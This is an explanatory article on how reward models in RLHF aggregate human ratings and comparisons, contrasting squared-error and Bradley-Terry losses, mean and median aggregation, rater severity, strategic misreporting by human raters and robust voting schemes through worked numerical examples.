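# How annotators' rating scales and disagreements shape learned reward models

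## From human ratings to a reward model

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and an AI system's response and returns a single number, meant to predict how people would judge the response. Developers build one because human judgment is slow and expensive, and training a language model by trial and error requires scores for far more responses than a hired team could read. People judge a sample of responses, the reward model learns to predict their judgments, and its scores are then used in place of theirs. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The developers of ChatGPT, Claude and Llama 3 all used it, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). For mathematics and code, a program can often check the answer. Newer training methods rely heavily on such checks but still use reward models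 for general requests, where no program can determine which answer is better.

Raters, also called annotators or labelers, supply the human judgments, and they often disagree. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, reports that its trained raters agreed about 73% of the time, so two raters picked different winners in roughly one comparison in four. Raters also use scales differently, and one may give 60 out of 100 to a response that another gives 80. A reward model has to turn these differing judgments into one number per response. How it handles the differences depends largely on the loss function, the formula that measures how far the model's predictions are from the human judgments, which training minimizes.

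### One prompt through the process

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models to summarize Reddit posts. In one post, a 20-year-old man asks for advice about his first ever date, a bike ride to the beach the next day with a girl he met at a festival. One model-written summary mentions that he met the girl a few days ago and asks what to bring and what to do. Another leaves out the girl but keeps the cycling, his nerves and the fact that it is his first date. The researchers' criterion was how faithfully a summary conveys the post to someone who can read only the summary, and a person applying it could reasonably prefer either one.

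For each post, Stiennon and colleagues drew summaries from several sources, including the model in training, its earlier version and the original human-written summaries. They sent these in pairs to hired raters, who picked the better one. To build the reward model, they took a copy of a language model that could already summarize, added a small output layer that returns one number, and trained the whole model so that the summary the rater preferred tended to get the higher number.

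In the last step, the language model writes new summaries, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model to produce summaries that score higher. A penalty, weighted by a constant β, keeps the language model close to its starting point, because the reward model is reliable only on text similar to its training data. Raters can then compare new samples to repeat the cycle. Raters preferred the summaries of a small model trained this way to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times its size trained only to imitate human summaries.

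Rejection sampling is a simpler use of the scores. The developer generates several responses to each prompt, keeps those with the highest scores and trains the language model to imitate them. This choice depends only on the order of the scores for each prompt. Reinforcement learning also depends on their size. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving β, which lets the language model drift further. A reward model that ranks responses correctly can therefore still harm reinforcement learning if the gaps between its scores are wrong.

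Developers can train on a reward model's scores without collecting human ratings themselves. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for training a language model, collected no new human judgments and took its rewards from an existing open reward model. It therefore also inherited whatever that reward model had learned from the human judgments used to train it.

### What a judgment records

Raters can express an opinion in several forms. The table shows how one imaginary rater might use each form to judge the two summaries of the beach post.

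| Form | The judgment | What it records | What it discards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating, 1 to 5 | First: 4. Second: 4. | A level for each response | Differences smaller than a step |
| Slider, 0 to 100 | First: 71. Second: 78. | A level, in fine steps | What 71 means to this rater |
| Comparison | The second is better. | The order of the two | How much better, and whether either is good |
| Graded comparison | The second is slightly better. | The order and a rough distance | Whether either is good |

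A coarse rating scale can hide preferences between responses. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), raters scored responses from 1 to 5, then compared the same responses on a graded scale with no option for a tie. Raters still showed a consistent preference for one response in 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness scores.

A slider avoids most such ties. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) asked 1,500 people from 75 countries to rate responses on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded each position as a number from 1 to 100 but hid the number so that people would not anchor on their earlier scores. Kirk and colleagues chose a slider partly because ratings can be converted into rankings but not the reverse, and partly because it shows how strongly someone prefers one response over another. They acknowledge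 that ratings take more thought than rankings and are harder to compare between people.

Reward models are usually trained on comparisons. A single ranking can supply many of them: InstructGPT's raters ranked between four and nine responses at a time, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs per prompt. When raters also record how strongly they prefer one response, that information is often discarded before training. Lambert points out in *Preference Data* that Anthropic's early work collected preferences on an eight-point scale, then kept only which response was preferred when training the reward model.

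### The two main losses

Squared error is the natural loss for ratings. For a dataset of N ratings it is

$$L_{\text{SE}}(\theta)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(r_\theta(x_i,y_i)-s_i\bigr)^2 .$$

Here $x_i$ is a prompt, $y_i$ a response to it, and $s_i$ the rating that a person gave. The reward model's score for the response is $r_\theta(x_i,y_i)$, and θ stands for the model's adjustable parameters, the numbers that training changes. A prediction that misses by one point costs 1, and one that misses by two points costs 4. Scores come out in the units of the rating scale, so a predicted 3.5 means three and a half points. (Which prediction makes the loss smallest when raters disagree is the subject of the first case.)

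For comparisons the usual choice is the Bradley-Terry loss, named after a statistical model of choice from 1952. It takes the probability that a person prefers one response to depend on the difference between two scores:

$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x)=\sigma\bigl(r_\theta(x,y_c)-r_\theta(x,y_r)\bigr),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}} .$$

The response the rater chose is $y_c$, the one the rater rejected is $y_r$, and the symbol ≻ means "is preferred to". The function σ squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. The loss is the negative logarithm of this probability, averaged over all comparisons:

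$$L_{\text{BT}}(\theta)=-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=1}^{M}\log\sigma\bigl(r_\theta(x_k,y_{c,k})-r_\theta(x_k,y_{r,k})\bigr),$$

where M is the number of comparisons and k counts through them. If the chosen response leads by two points, that comparison adds about 0.13 to the sum. If it trails by two, it adds about 2.13, so confident mistakes are costly.

The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score would change nothing, and a score of 3.5 is meaningful only relative to the scores of the alternatives. Because the zero point is arbitrary, Stiennon and colleagues set it after training by shifting all scores so that the human-written summaries averaged zero.

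A less common third option, ordinal loss, treats the points of a scale as ordered categories. Unlike squared error, it does not assume that the step from 1 to 2 is as wide as the step from 4 to 5.

Developers who have ratings can train on them directly or convert them into pairs, so the form of the data does not determine the choice of loss. It is unclear which approach is better. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) lists earlier experiments in mathematical reasoning and speech quality where training on pairs did better, and others, including some on Atari games, where neither approach was consistently better.

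### The rater is not an input

Both formulas have variables for the prompt and the response but none for the rater. *PEBS* (Raj, 2026), a workshop paper on correcting for individual raters, describes the standard approach as pooling everyone's judgments and dropping the index that identifies the rater. If a strict rater and a generous one both give a response 40, the reward model receives the same training signal from each, even though they meant different things by the score.

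Knowing who gave each rating could help to interpret the numbers during training, even though the finished model has to score responses for people in general. Often this information is lost before training begins. For each pair of responses, Wang and colleagues averaged the three most similar judgments and rounded the result. As *Whose Gold?* (2026) notes, the HelpSteer2 dataset comes without rater identities, and preference datasets that keep each rater's labels are scarce. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) used each judgment's position in the list as the best available substitute for rater identities in HelpSteer2.

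### Three raters, four responses

Researchers in educational testing have long studied how essay graders differ, and their terms also apply to people who rate AI outputs. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) describes two recurring tendencies. Severity is the tendency to give lower scores than other raters do to work of the same quality, and its opposite is leniency. Centrality is the tendency to stay near the middle of the scale, and its opposite is extremity.

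In the invented example below, three raters score the same four responses from 0 to 100. The quality of the responses rises in equal steps from 0 to 3.

| Rater | Quality 0 | Quality 1 | Quality 2 | Quality 3 | Mean | Offset | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 50 | 70 | 90 | 60 | 30 | 20 |
| B | 10 | 30 | 50 | 70 | 40 | 10 | 20 |
| C | 44 | 48 | 52 | 56 | 50 | 44 | 4 |

Rater B is severe compared with A, by 20 points on every response. Rater C shows centrality. The last two columns express the same habits in the terms Raj uses, where

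rating = slope × quality + offset + random error.

The offset is the baseline a rater scores from, and the slope is the number of scale points the rater gives to one unit of quality. Nobody can observe quality directly, so Raj uses the reward model's own score instead. Offset and slope do not correspond exactly to leniency and centrality. C has the highest offset of the three raters but is not the most lenient, because C gives the best response 56, while even the severe B gives it 70. A rater whose scores all lay between 85 and 95 would have a low slope but no centrality.

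All three raters put the responses in the same order. If they had compared the responses in pairs instead of scoring them, their answers would have been identical, with no effect from severity or centrality. Pairs built from scores avoid these effects only if both scores come from the same rater. C gives the worst response 44 and B gives the second-worst 30, so a developer who paired those two ratings would label the worse response the winner.

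### Why two ratings differ

Real raters' scores agree less closely. Suppose one person gives the nervous summary of the beach post 80 and another gives it 40. They may think equally well of it but use the scale differently, with the second reserving 80 for outstanding work. In that case, they would rank a batch of summaries in much the same order, and shifting and stretching one person's scores would bring them close to the other's.

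The two raters may also differ in values. The first may want a summary to convey how the writer feels, while the second wants the facts. Each would give the same answer again next week, and shifting or stretching their ratings could not reconcile them, because they order the summaries differently. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this from another possibility, that the two read the question differently. Asked which response is more "helpful", one rater may look for information, another for emotional support and a third for something to act on. Ghafouri and colleagues regard this as a fault to be fixed in the instructions, not a conflict of values that a model should represent. The line is hard to draw, since what people value also influences how they read a vague word.

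The 40 could also have been an accident. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) models a careless rater as someone who judges some items properly and decides the rest by coin flip. If a careful reader would prefer the first response 90% of the time, and the rater is careful on 80% of items, the rater picks it 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 82% of the time, which makes a clear preference look weaker than it is. Diligent people are inconsistent too. Ghafouri and colleagues draw on sixty years of survey research in which respondents made up a preference on the spot or answered without having any opinion. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish treat inconsistency as random error, which more ratings should average out. But Ghafouri and colleagues found that in two datasets it leaned in one direction, and averaging does not remove that kind of error.

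If a dataset has only one rating per response and doesn't record who gave it, it contains just the 80 and the 40, and any of these explanations fits. The cases below show which explanations can't be told apart when training with squared error, and how this differs with Bradley-Terry loss.

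## Squared error when one rater disagrees with the rest

Suppose five raters score a response 4, 4, 4, 4 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 5. A reward model has to return a single number for this response. The number that minimizes squared error is 3.4, while 4 minimizes absolute error, which counts the size of each miss without squaring it.

### The mean and the median

If the model predicts p, its total squared error on the five ratings is

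$$4(4-p)^2+(1-p)^2 .$$

The total is smallest where its slope is zero, so −8(4 − p) − 2(1 − p) = 0, which gives 10p = 34 and p = 3.4. For any ratings $s_1,\dots,s_n$ the same step gives

$$2\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p-s_i)=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}s_i .$$

The mean therefore minimizes squared error, even when no rater gave that score.

Suppose four raters give a 4 and one gives a 1. For a prediction p between 1 and 4, the total absolute error is 4(4 − p) + (p − 1) = 15 − 3p, which falls by 3 for every point that p rises. Above 4, the total rises by 5 per point, so the minimum is at 4. In general, raising the prediction slightly brings it closer to every rating above it and further from every rating below it. The total therefore falls as long as more ratings lie above the prediction than below it, and stops falling at the median, the middle rating in sorted order.

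Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that a model that learns from people by minimizing squared error learns each response's average score over the "hidden context". Hidden context is anything that affects a judgment but is not an input to the model, such as who the rater is. The proof assumes unlimited data and a model that can set each response's score independently.

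The choice between mean and median can change which response ranks first. Suppose the raters give a second response 3, 3, 3, 4 and 5.

| Response | Ratings | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4, 4, 4, 4, 1 | 3.4 | 4 |
| Second | 3, 3, 3, 4, 5 | 3.6 | 3 |

The second response scores 0.2 points higher than the first under squared error, but the first scores a full point higher under absolute error. A developer using rejection sampling would therefore train the language model to imitate a different response depending on the loss, even though the ten ratings are the same.

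### Each rater's pull on the prediction

Training moves the prediction in small steps that lower the loss, and each rating contributes to the direction and size of the step. Call this contribution the rater's pull. Under squared error it is 2(s − p), twice the distance from the prediction to the rating. Under absolute error it is +1 for a rating above the prediction and −1 for a rating below, whatever the distance. At a prediction of 3.4 the pulls are:

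| Raters | Rating | Pull, squared error | Pull, absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four raters | 4 | +1.2 each | +1 each |
| Fifth rater | 1 | −4.8 | −1 |
| Total | | 0 | +3 |

If four raters give a 4 and the fifth gives a 1, the prediction that minimizes squared error is 3.4. The 1 is four times as far from that prediction as each 4 is, so it balances the other four ratings. Minimizing absolute error instead gives a prediction of 4, because most of the raters chose it.

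The distance between a rating and the prediction matters under every power of the error except exactly 1. If the loss cubes the size of each error, distance matters more than under squared error, and the best prediction falls to 3. If the loss raises each error to the power 1.5, a rating's pull on the prediction grows only with the square root of its distance, and the best prediction is about 3.82.

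### Disagreement adds to the loss without changing the score

Let m be the mean of the ratings. Each miss p − s splits into two parts, (p − m) and (m − s). Squaring and averaging over the raters produces a cross term, 2(p − m) times the average of (m − s), and that average is zero because deviations from a mean cancel. This leaves

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p-s_i)^2=(p-m)^2+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(s_i-m)^2 .$$

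The last term is the variance of the ratings, which measures how much the raters disagree. For the first response the variance is 1.44, so predicting 3.4 gives an average loss of 1.44, and predicting 4 gives an average loss of 0.36 + 1.44 = 1.80.

Training can reduce only the squared difference between the prediction and the mean rating, because the variance of the ratings does not depend on the prediction. A response rated 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 and another rated 1, 1, 3, 5, 5 both have a mean of 3. Their variances are 0 and 3.2, but the gradient of the total squared error is the same for both at every possible prediction, so the model learns the same score for both. Absolute error doesn't separate them either, since both medians are 3. To identify which response is divisive, a developer needs a model that predicts the spread of ratings as well as their center.

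The variance also makes a model's mistakes harder to find. A correct prediction of 3 for the divisive response has an average loss of 3.2, while a badly wrong prediction of 1.5 for the unanimous response has a loss of only 2.25. Sorting the data by loss would rank the correct prediction as the more likely error, and a developer who deleted high-loss examples as noise would delete the responses on which people disagree. Two models can still be compared on the same test ratings, since the variance adds the same amount to both losses. But a loss of 1.5 on its own could come from a perfect model on divisive responses or a poor model on uncontroversial ones. Distinguishing the two requires an estimate of the variance, which takes more than one rating per response.

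### Every rater's label or the average

A developer with several ratings per response can train on each rating separately or average them first. If response j has $n_j$ ratings with mean $m_j$, the identity gives the total squared error over all individual ratings as

$$\sum_j n_j\,(p_j-m_j)^2+\text{a constant}.$$

When every response has the same number of ratings, the squared error on the individual ratings equals the squared error on the averages multiplied by that number, plus a constant. The same predictions therefore minimize both, however simple or complex the model is, and averaging the ratings before training discards no information that training would have used.

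When responses have different numbers of ratings, training on individual ratings gives more weight to the responses with more ratings. This would not affect a model flexible enough to match every mean exactly, but real reward models have to compromise between responses, so the weights matter. Suppose a model cannot distinguish a response with five ratings averaging 3.4 from another with a single rating of 5. Trained on the six individual ratings, it gives both responses 22/6, or about 3.67. Trained on the two averages, it gives them (3.4 + 5)/2 = 4.2. Weighting each average by its number of ratings gives 3.67 again. Rater numbers vary in real datasets such as HelpSteer2, where three to five people judged each pair of responses, according to *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025).

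A developer can also draw one rater at random each time a response comes up in training. *Ensemble Diversity Optimization for Subjective Supervision* (2026) uses this method by default and describes it as an unbiased estimate of the expected loss over all the raters. The individual training steps are noisier, however. For models that predict categories, *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) derives the extra noise, which is zero when raters agree and grows as they disagree. For squared error, the variance of the gradient with respect to the predicted rating is four times the variance of the ratings, or 12.8 for the ratings 1, 1, 3, 5, 5 and zero for five 3s. Drawing a new rater each time matters because a flexible model trained for long enough on only one rating per response can memorize that rating. It would then predict 4 or 1 for the first response, instead of the 3.4 it would have learned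 from the full set of ratings.

These equivalences depend on the developer taking the mean. A majority vote turns 4, 4, 4, 4, 1 into 4, and so does averaging the three most similar judgments, the rule that Wang and colleagues applied to comparisons in HelpSteer2. Zhang and colleagues trained one squared-error reward model on every rater's label in HelpSteer2 and another on labels combined by majority vote. They measured the average gap between the predicted scores for the two responses in each held-out pair. Where no rater had rejected the majority's choice, the gap was 0.68 points for the model with all the labels and 1.57 for the model with majority labels. Where most raters had called a tie, the gaps were 0.34 and 0.86. Dropping the dissenters probably doesn't fully explain the larger gaps under majority labels, because the gap more than doubled even on pairs where raters largely agreed.

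Whether it is better to keep every label or aggregate them seems to depend on how well the model fits the way people produce labels. *How many labelers do you have?* (Cheng, Asi and Duchi, 2022) finds in a theoretical analysis that keeping all the labels makes it easier to train a well-calibrated model. If methods that use every label match the true labeling process or can learn it, they also learn faster than methods that use aggregated labels. Otherwise, methods that use aggregated labels are more robust.

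With absolute error, training on the five individual ratings leads to a prediction of 4, their median, while training on their average leads to 3.4. If a dataset contains only averages, no choice of loss can recover the median.

### Gaining by exaggeration

So far we have assumed that the fifth rater's 1 is honest. Suppose instead that this rater thinks the response deserves a 3 and knows that the developer will average the scores. An honest 3 would make the mean 3.8, while a 1 lowers it to 3.4, closer to the rater's 3. Lowering the mean to exactly 3 would take a rating of −1, so the rater's best choice is 1, the lowest rating on the scale. The developer sees the same ratings (4, 4, 4, 4, 1) whether the 1 is honest or strategic.

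The other raters can exaggerate too. Hossain and Shah (2020), in *The Effect of Strategic Noise in Linear Regression*, study where this leads when the scale has a top and a bottom. They look for an equilibrium, a set of reports that no rater can improve on by changing only their own. For averaging, they cite an earlier result by Renault and Trannoy that every equilibrium has the same outcome. With the scale stretched to run from 0 to 1, it is

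$$\operatorname{median}\left(y_1,\dots,y_n,\;0,\tfrac{1}{n},\tfrac{2}{n},\dots,1\right),$$

where $y_i$ is what rater i really thinks.

Suppose the raters' true opinions of the first response are 4, 4, 4, 4 and 1. The fifth rater cannot go below 1, but three of the others can raise their reports to 5, which makes the ratings 5, 5, 5, 4 and 1 and the mean 4. If the true opinions of the second response are 3, 3, 3, 4 and 5, the two raters who want a higher score report 5, the other three report 1, 2 and 2, and the mean is 3. In both cases, the mean of the strategic reports equals the median of the honest opinions. The first response now ranks above the second, whereas the means of the honest opinions, 3.4 and 3.6, would rank it below.

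This does not always happen. Raters with true opinions of 5, 5, 5, 1 and 1 have no room to exaggerate, so the mean stays at 3.4 although the median is 5. The limits of the scale can also give one rater great influence. Suppose four raters think a response deserves 5 and a fifth, using a slider, thinks 4.2. Honest ratings average 4.84. If the fifth reports 1, the mean is exactly 4.2, and the other four, already at the maximum, cannot raise it. The squared error against everyone's true opinions is then five times what honest ratings would have given. Hossain and Shah prove that this ratio can grow in proportion to the number of raters, even if only one of them is strategic. They also find that raters can manipulate any loss that raises distance to a power above 1, because a rating farther from the fitted value still pulls it harder.

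There is some evidence that people misreport in this way. *Tight Efficiency Guarantees for Strategyproof Linear Regression* (Huang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the clothing chain Zara, which used store managers' shipment requests to forecast demand. Managers often inflated their requests when popular items were scarce. The paper also cites a laboratory study by Perote and colleagues, which found more misreporting under ordinary squared-error regression than under a method that doesn't reward it. Hired raters probably have less motive to misreport than store managers, since they rarely see or use the model trained on their ratings. Volunteers who care about what a system recommends have more motive than hired raters. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that asking raters for comparisons instead of ratings doesn't avoid the problem.

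### What the median prevents

If the developer takes the median, a rater who thinks 3 when the other four say 4 gains nothing by reporting 1, because the median is 4 either way. More generally, a rater whose true opinion is below the median can raise the median by misreporting, but cannot lower it. A method is strategyproof if no one can ever do better by misreporting. With an even number of raters, the median is strategyproof only under a fixed rule, such as always taking the lower of the two middle ratings. The usual practice of averaging the two can be manipulated. For example, honest ratings of 3 and 4 give 3.5, but the first rater can get 3 by reporting 2.

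Absolute error extends this protection from a single score to a whole model, under certain conditions. *Strategyproof Linear Regression in High Dimensions* (Chen, Podimata and colleagues, 2018) builds on a result by Dekel and colleagues to show that no group of people can misreport so that some members gain and none lose, even if the developer weights some people's errors more heavily or adds a convex penalty to keep the model simple. The proof assumes that each person supplies one label and cares only about the prediction for their own item, and that the developer chooses from a convex set of models, where a blend of any two permitted models is also permitted. Raters of AI responses usually score many items, and neural networks of a fixed size do not form a convex set. The proof therefore would not cover a reward model trained with absolute error, although switching to absolute error would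 still limit the pull of extreme ratings.

The guarantee also depends on what raters want. *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2024) considers raters who want the system to adopt their own report. If the system adopts the median, these raters all converge on the same number, which may not reflect what any of them thinks.

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, fit a separate linear reward model to each rater's comparisons and take the median of each parameter, with an allowance for uncertainty in the estimates. This requires rater identities, which many preference datasets lack. Under further assumptions about the data and the available behaviors, a rater can gain little by misreporting, and less as data accumulates. They also prove that, without such assumptions, any fully strategyproof method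 achieves, in the worst case, at most 1/k of the best possible average satisfaction among k raters.

### What the median costs

One drawback of predicting the median is a higher squared error. By the identity above, that error is the variance plus the squared distance between the median and the mean. The distance is never more than one standard deviation, the square root of the variance, so the squared error at most doubles. It rises from 1.44 to 1.80 for the first response and from 0.64 to 1.00 for the second. Huang and colleagues show how the bound worsens for models that fit more than one number. For a linear model with d adjustable coefficients, a strategyproof method without randomness can guarantee, at best, a squared error of d + 1 times the minimum. Such a bound would be of little use for a model with billions of parameters.

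A more serious cost is that the median does not depend on how strongly a minority feels. If the fifth rater's score changes from 1 to 3.9, the median remains 4. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe an imaginary chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. For a low-income student, the information may decide whether college is affordable. Their example uses comparisons, but invented ratings from 0 to 100 show the same conflict between mean and median:

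| Answer | Four high-income students | One low-income student | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions the grant | 60 each | 100 | 68 | 60 |
| Leaves it out | 65 each | 10 | 54 | 65 |

Squared error favors mentioning the grant and absolute error favors leaving it out. The mean looks clearly better here, but Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Averaging gives weight to strong feelings only by treating every rating as an accurate measure of them, so a 10 from someone who needs the information moves the mean as much as a 10 from someone who is exaggerating or who uses the low end of the scale freely.

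### Losses that cap the pull

Robust losses compromise between the mean and the median. The best known is the Huber loss, under which a rater's influence grows with the distance between their rating and the prediction up to a threshold, then stays constant. With a threshold of one point, the best prediction is 3.75 for ratings of 4, 4, 4, 4, 1 and 3.5 for 3, 3, 3, 4, 5. The first response ranks higher at any threshold below 1.6 points and the second at any threshold above it, so this seemingly technical setting determines how much a dissenting rater counts. A rater who thinks 3 while the others say 4 can still lower the prediction slightly by exaggerating. Giving a 1 moves it from 3.8 to 3.75, compared with 3.4 under squared error.

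Tournesol, a public platform where volunteers judge which YouTube videos should be recommended more widely, uses a loss from this family. *Solidago* (Hoang, Beylerian et al., 2022) describes the platform's software, which has processed over 190,000 comparisons from over 10,000 active users, covering more than 35,000 videos. The software first estimates a separate set of scores for each user from that user's comparisons, then puts the users on a common scale, and finally combines their scores for each video. In that last step, each user's influence has a fixed maximum, called the user's voting right. Users can receive a larger voting right if they have a hard-to-fake email address or if other users vouch for them.

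Capping the pull isn't enough when few people have judged an item. If only one person has rated it, the mean and the median both equal that person's score. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Sparse Voting*, therefore add a term that holds the result near a default score of zero:

$$\hat z=\arg\min_{z}\;\frac{z^2}{2L}+\sum_{i}|z-s_i| .$$

Each rater pulls the score with a force of at most 1, and the new term pulls it back toward zero with a force of z/L. Adding or removing one rater can therefore move the score by at most L, a limit that the developer sets. If 3 is the zero point of the five-point scale and L is 0.1, a lone rating of 1 moves the score only from 3 to 2.9. The five ratings 4, 4, 4, 4, 1 have a net upward pull of 3 and give a score of 3.3. With fifty raters in the same proportions, the score reaches the ordinary median of 4.

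Tournesol replaces the median with the 0.2 quantile, the score with about a fifth of the voting weight below it. Hoang and colleagues chose this to favor videos that nearly everyone finds good over videos that half the users love and half detest. Ignoring the pull toward zero, the ratings 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 have a 0.2 quantile of 3 and the ratings 1, 1, 3, 5, 5 have a 0.2 quantile of 1, even though both sets have a mean and median of 3.

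In simulations by Hoang and colleagues, a larger L gave more accurate scores when most users were trustworthy, while a smaller L gave more protection against hostile users. They report that several active users welcomed the new software, but they did not survey users systematically.

Allouah and colleagues also offer a protected version of the mean, which preserves more about how strongly people feel. It limits how far any score can lie from a robust center and relaxes that limit as more people vote. One rater can move the result by at most L. If all scores lie within Δ of zero, the result is guaranteed to equal the ordinary mean once 8Δ/L people have rated the item. On a five-point scale shifted so that 3 becomes zero, Δ is 2, so setting L to 0.1 requires 160 raters per response, far more than the three to five in HelpSteer2. Raising L to 1 lowers the requirement to 16, but one rater could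 then move a score by up to a full point.

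## How squared error and pairwise loss rank the same answers differently

A reward model trained with squared error learns each response's mean rating. If the developer asks the same raters for comparisons instead and trains with Bradley-Terry loss, the model can rank the responses in the opposite order, even when every rater is honest and consistent.

In the invented example below, raters score two answers to one prompt on a 10-point scale.

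| Raters | Answer A | Answer B | Which they prefer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 6 | 5 | A |
| 40% | 1 | 9 | B |
| Mean | 4.0 | 6.6 | |

Squared error ranks B first by 2.6 points. But A wins 60% of comparisons, and Bradley-Terry training fits that share by ranking A first, with a lead of log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

Now suppose the 40% still prefer B but stay near the middle of the scale, giving A a 5 and B a 6. The mean ratings become 5.6 for A and 5.4 for B, so squared error now ranks A first, as the pairwise loss does. No rater's preference has changed, so the comparisons and the Bradley-Terry scores stay the same.

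The order under squared error depends on how far apart the minority rates the two answers. The majority's one-point gap adds 0.6 × 1 to A's lead, and a minority gap of d points subtracts 0.4 × d, so B ranks first whenever d is above 1.5.

The gap between the minority's ratings may be wide because A contains an error that matters only to people in their situation, or because these raters use the ends of the scale for everything. As with the Pell Grant ratings earlier, squared error gives the gap the same weight in both cases. Comparisons remove both the raters' scale habits and the strength of their preferences, because neither affects which answer a rater picks.

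### Bradley-Terry training and the Borda count

With only two responses, Bradley-Terry training follows the majority. With more, as Siththaranjan and colleagues prove, it ranks them by a voting rule called the Borda count, after the 18th-century French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda. A response's Borda count is its average share of comparisons won against the alternatives. If there are n responses, and p(a,b) is the share of judgments that favor a over b, then

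$$\mathrm{BC}(a)=\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{b\neq a}p(a,b).$$

(The paper's own definition also counts each response as tying with itself, which changes the numbers but never the order.) Their Theorem 3.1 states that the learned scores r satisfy

$$r(a)>r(b)\quad\text{exactly when}\quad \mathrm{BC}(a)>\mathrm{BC}(b).$$

The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a model that can give each response any score. It also assumes that the order in which raters see the two responses has no effect. The raters don't have to follow the Bradley-Terry formula, and the hidden context can take any form.

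The proof starts from the minimum of the loss, where a small change to any one score brings no improvement. For response a this means

$$\sum_{b\neq a}\bigl[\sigma(r(a)-r(b))-p(a,b)\bigr]=0 .$$

In other words, the wins that the model predicts for a response, added up over its opponents, equal the wins that raters actually gave it. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, finish the argument quickly. Add a tie of the response with itself, worth σ(0) = ½, to both totals:

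$$\tfrac12+\sum_{b\neq a}p(a,b)=f(r(a)),\qquad f(t)=\sum_{b}\sigma(t-r(b)).$$

The sum in f now runs over every response, so f is the same function whichever response is on the left. Because f always increases with t, a response with more wins must have a higher score.

If one response wins every comparison, the loss keeps falling as that response's score grows and never reaches a minimum. Siththaranjan and colleagues add a small penalty on large scores to prevent this, and the theorem still holds. The underlying identity is much older than reward models. Halpern and colleagues trace it to Zermelo and note that Bradley and Terry rediscovered it, though early versions assumed that people's choices followed the Bradley-Terry formula.

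### Second place for a majority winner

The two losses can disagree even when the majority prefers the response with the higher mean. Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example. The numbers below are utilities, meaning how much each person values a response.

| Response | Utility | Mean | Share of comparisons won | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 for 60% of people, 0 for the rest | 6.0 | 60% against Y, 60% against Z | 0.60 |
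| Y | 3 for 90% of people, 1 for the rest | 2.8 | 40% against X, 90% against Z | 0.65 |
| Z | 2 for everyone | 2.0 | 40% against X, 10% against Y | 0.25 |

X has the highest mean, and a majority prefers it to each of the others. Bradley-Terry training still ranks Y first, because Y beats Z so often. The model gives each response a single score, so it cannot reproduce all three pairwise shares at once. In this example, Y scores about 0.15 higher than X, so the model predicts that 54% of people prefer Y to X, although 60% actually prefer X. It also predicts that X beats Z 74% of the time, although the true figure is 60%. The two errors offset each other, so X's predicted wins add up to the right total.

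The result also depends on how often Z appears. Halpern and colleagues' version of the theorem covers pairs drawn from any distribution over responses, as long as the two draws are independent. In this example, it puts Y first if Z makes up more than a quarter of the draws and X first if Z makes up less. A developer who samples many responses from a language model will often get one answer in several wordings, and these near-duplicates can change the order of other answers even if no rater changes their mind. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) finds a related problem when raters attend to some pairs more closely than to others. The fitted scores can then depend as much on which pairs the developer asked about as on what people value.

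Preparing the labels differently can also change the winner. According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent projects replace the raters' split on each pair with a majority vote before training. The model then ranks responses by how many head-to-head majorities they win, a method known as the Copeland rule. X wins two, Y wins one and Z wins none, so X returns to first place.

Halpern and colleagues say the Borda count favors responses that are acceptable to many people over ones with narrower but stronger support. Critics of the rule say this rewards blandness. In the example, 60% of people would get a response they rate 3 instead of one they rate 10, while the other 40% would avoid a response they rate 0.

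### Percentiles in place of ratings

Siththaranjan and colleagues compare the two rules in another way, using each response's percentile among all the responses as scored by each rater. The average of a response's percentiles over raters is its Borda count, if a response is counted as tying with itself. Bradley-Terry training therefore ranks responses by their average percentile, while squared error ranks them by their average score. The three raters in the opening section have identical percentiles, despite their different offsets and slopes.

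Percentiles can preserve some information about intensity if other responses fall between the two being compared. Suppose the raters in the 60/40 example also compare a third answer, C. The majority gives it a 3, below both A and B, and the minority gives it a 5, between them. B wins 40% of its comparisons with A and all of those with C, for a Borda count of 0.7. A wins 60% against each, for a count of 0.6. Bradley-Terry training therefore puts B first, although 60% of raters prefer A to B. The minority's wide gap between A and B affects the result only because C falls inside it.

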